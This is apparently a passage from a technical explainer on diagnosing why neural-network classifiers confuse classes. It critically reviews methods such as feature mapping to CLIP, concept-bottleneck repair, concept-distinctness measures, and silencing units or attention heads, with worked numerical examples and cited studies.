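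Hu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's features to CLIP's. For each misclassified photograph, they compared CLIP's classification of the photograph with its classification of the mapped features. If both were correct, the features seemed good enough, so Hu and colleagues attributed the error to the head. If CLIP classified the photograph correctly but gave a different answer for the mapped features, they attributed the error to the encoder.

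| | All classes | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by ResNet18 | 163 | 28 |
| Classified correctly by CLIP | 145 | 22 |
| Encoder errors | 61 | 8 |
| Head errors | 84 | 14 |

The 14 head errors are 64% of the usable truck images, but with so few images the 95% interval runs from 43% to 80%. Across all classes, the share is 58%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 66%.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by damaging parts of the network, randomizing some of the weights. The method correctly attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder when they damaged layers throughout the encoder, and 98% to the head when they damaged the head. But when they damaged only the third group of layers in the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. The method can therefore detect widespread damage but may attribute a fault in one part of the encoder to the head. Natural errors could easily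 come from such local faults, so some of the 84 errors attributed to the head may come from the encoder.

A second problem comes from how the test chooses its images. CLIP picks the class whose caption vector t_c, scaled to length 1, makes the smallest angle with the translated features Mz + d. The length of Mz + d is the same for every class, so this amounts to picking the class with the highest

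t_c·(Mz + d) = (Mᵀt_c)·z + t_c·d.

The test replaces one linear head on the network's features z with another. Two equally accurate heads will usually misclassify somewhat different images. If the second head corrects half of the first head's errors, the test will count those as head errors, even if the second head makes just as many new ones. A fair comparison also has to count the images that only the original head gets right.

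Hu and colleagues also looked for the concepts behind the truck errors. They compared how strongly the features of each image matched pairs of concepts, such as wheels and wings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the encoder errors differed from correctly classified trucks by an average of 0.115, and the head errors by 0.077. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because averages over eight images vary more than averages over 14. They suggest that the network struggles with wheels and text, which an editing test could check.

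With a designed code, testing the features with a new readout can also misidentify the cause of a confusion. The six-unit code gives 0 and 8 the same codeword, so training may remove differences between them from the features too. A new readout would then fail to separate the two digits, even though the code caused the confusion. Retraining the whole network with a code that gives them different codewords would reveal this.

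### Correcting a named concept

Some methods try to find a confusion's cause and correct it in one step. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept bottleneck. This type of classifier first scores an image for named concepts, such as "shade of purple", and then picks the class from those scores. A person can see which concepts count for or against each class.

The method first selects the classes a network confuses most often. It then fits a concept bottleneck that imitates the network's outputs for those classes, and removes the concepts that count against the true class or in favour of a wrong one. Finally, it trains the original network to match the corrected outputs for the confused classes and its previous outputs for the rest.

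Accuracy rose in every test, by about one percentage point on average and 2.64 points at most. In six comparisons, removing the selected concepts raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points, while removing random concepts as a control raised it by 0.30 points. About two-fifths of the gain in these comparisons therefore did not depend on which concepts the method removed, and may have come from the extra training.

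The repairs also corrected errors outside the confused classes. On photographs of flowers, 52 of the 144 errors corrected across three networks involved none of the selected classes. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the removed concepts caused the confusion.

Xiong and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to rate the removed concepts, and the volunteers generally found them relevant to both confused classes. This shows that the concepts are plausible, but the volunteers could not know whether the network used them. For sword lilies mistaken for bougainvillea, one removed concept was a "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". Neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike found in arum lilies, so the name must refer to something else near the centre.

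Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, studied the link between concepts and confusions without changing the networks. They compared a good and a poor version of each of two networks on photographs that can have several labels. They measured how distinct two concepts are as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions in the network's activity.

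For the label "person", the good versions had more distinct concepts than the poor versions (0.76 and 0.71, compared with 0.48 and 0.43) and lower confusion scores (0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 and 0.28). This doesn't show that indistinct concepts cause confusions, because any measure that improves with training would probably show the same pattern.

The examples of context are more useful. Explanations for "tennis racket" mostly showed people. In a set of railway images, a network with 96% accuracy relied heavily on platforms and staircases to recognise people, according to the explanations. Amjad and colleagues judged which concepts belonged to a class, so these findings are partly subjective. A stronger test would be to remove the platform from an image and check whether the network still finds the person.

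### Silencing units

If the evidence suggests that the readout causes a confusion, one can silence a unit by fixing its activity, usually at zero, and see how the confusion matrix changes. The results are easy to misread, even when every unit is perfect.

In the six-unit code, the closed-curve unit responds equally to 0, 6, 8 and 9. Silencing it turns the codeword for 9 into the codeword for 7, so the classifier misreads every 9. A 6 becomes 001001, which is equally close to the codewords for 6 and 7, so half of the sixes are still classified correctly. Zeros and eights become 000000, which is equally close to the codewords for five digits, and accuracy on them falls from 50% to 20%. The loss of accuracy on each digit depends on which other codewords are nearby, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the unit responds to that digit.

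Silencing a unit can nearly eliminate accuracy on a class that the unit does not distinguish. In the earlier example, the decoder subtracts 0.8 times the pen-thickness unit's activity from another unit's activity and outputs 9 if the result is high. If the pen-thickness unit's activity averages 5, setting it to zero raises the result by about 4 on average, so the decoder classifies almost every image as a 9. Accuracy on fours drops to nearly zero, which wrongly suggests that the unit represents 4. Fixing the unit at its average reduces accuracy on both digits from 80% to 69%, which is a fairer measure of the unit's contribution.

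An experiment on sound shows a similar problem. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) silenced 26 neurons that responded selectively to both classical music and jazz. They highlight that the network got better at recognising country and pop, and suggest it had relied too heavily on those neurons. Silencing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech did reduce accuracy on those two emotions. Silencing random neurons had no effect on the music and smaller, scattered effects on the speech, so the selected neurons did matter. But the music result shows that the classes a unit responds to need not be the ones that change when it is silenced.

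The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit doesn't matter because silencing it does nothing. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-unit code can correct any three wrong units, so if every unit is right, silencing any three changes no answers. Silencing them one at a time would therefore make it look as if none of the 15 matters.

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of the units in one layer at a time and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. In a network that classified images of digits, accuracy fell most for 7 and least for 3, although the two digits were equally well separated in a map of the images. The network may have used more of its units for 7, or it may have stored 3 more redundantly, but the experiment could not show which.

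In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, removing units from the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and by only 0.4 on another. Response bias could contribute to such a gap, because a damaged network that predicts one class too often will keep high accuracy on that class. The confusion matrix column for that class would show whether this happened.

In *Linking in Style* (2024), Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube changed the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of an image network one at a time. An image generator turned each altered pattern of activity into a new picture, which they showed to the network. Among five breeds of dog, some units strongly affected only one breed and a few affected several. No single unit strongly affected the Border Collie. The network must still represent that breed, probably through many units that can substitute for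 each other. The results may not carry over to photographs, because the pictures were all artificial and altering one unit could change several things in a picture.

Newer studies test groups as well as single units. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost nothing. They then compared removing larger groups, measuring the change in the model's prediction by the KL divergence, which is zero if the prediction stays the same:

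| Neurons removed from six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are nearly always active | 3.15 |
| All except the six and those four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons usually changed little. The last row shows that the six neurons are nearly sufficient in those layers, which contain 86,016 neurons. Removing only the six did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in those layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons then pushed the prediction towards other words. The damage from silencing a group can therefore overstate its contribution. However, even with up to 128 neurons per group, the method could explain the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new texts.

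Models differ in how much their parts compensate for each other. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, in models that read both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, silencing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, silencing just one head never produced the change. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

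Retraining a network after removing part of it tests whether the network can learn to do without that part. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tried this with individual connections. Networks recovered almost fully after losing most groups of strong connections, but not after losing a narrow band around the strongest 0.1%. A part that a network can replace may still have caused a confusion before its removal, so retraining is a poor test of cause.

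To test whether a group of readout units causes fours to be read as nines, one can fix each unit in the group at its average activity, then count the fours read as nines and the nines read as fours. Random groups of the same size serve as a control. One can then keep the group active and fix the other units instead. If the confusion disappears in the first test and remains in the second, the group is probably responsible. If overall accuracy falls sharply in either test, the result is weak evidence about this pair.

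### Other misleading inferences

A class can attract many errors without resembling the classes that are mistaken for it. After one pass through the training images, ResNet-50 was only about 3% accurate and predicted "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum" far too often. When Fröhlich and colleagues trained it again from the same starting weights with the images in a different order, it still overpredicted "computer keyboard", but "road" and "bear" replaced the other two. At this stage, the order of the images explains some of the overpredicted classes better than resemblance does.

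Two networks may struggle with the same class because the class is hard or because their shared training data is flawed. Otters and girls were among the five hardest of the 100 classes for both ResNet-50 and the transformer. Two random lists of five would share at least two classes only about 2% of the time, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that some classes are intrinsically harder. But both networks learned from the same photographs, and poor images or ambiguous labels would affect both. Testing both networks on a new collection of photographs would help separate these explanations.

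Resemblance between two classes does not show that they share units, so this should be checked in their response profiles. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports that classes with similar images did not necessarily excite the same units, or suffer from the removal of the same ones.

Confusions that match a human category may have a cause other than that category. NETtalk's vowel confusions roughly followed tongue position, but Rosenberg traced the pattern to English spelling.
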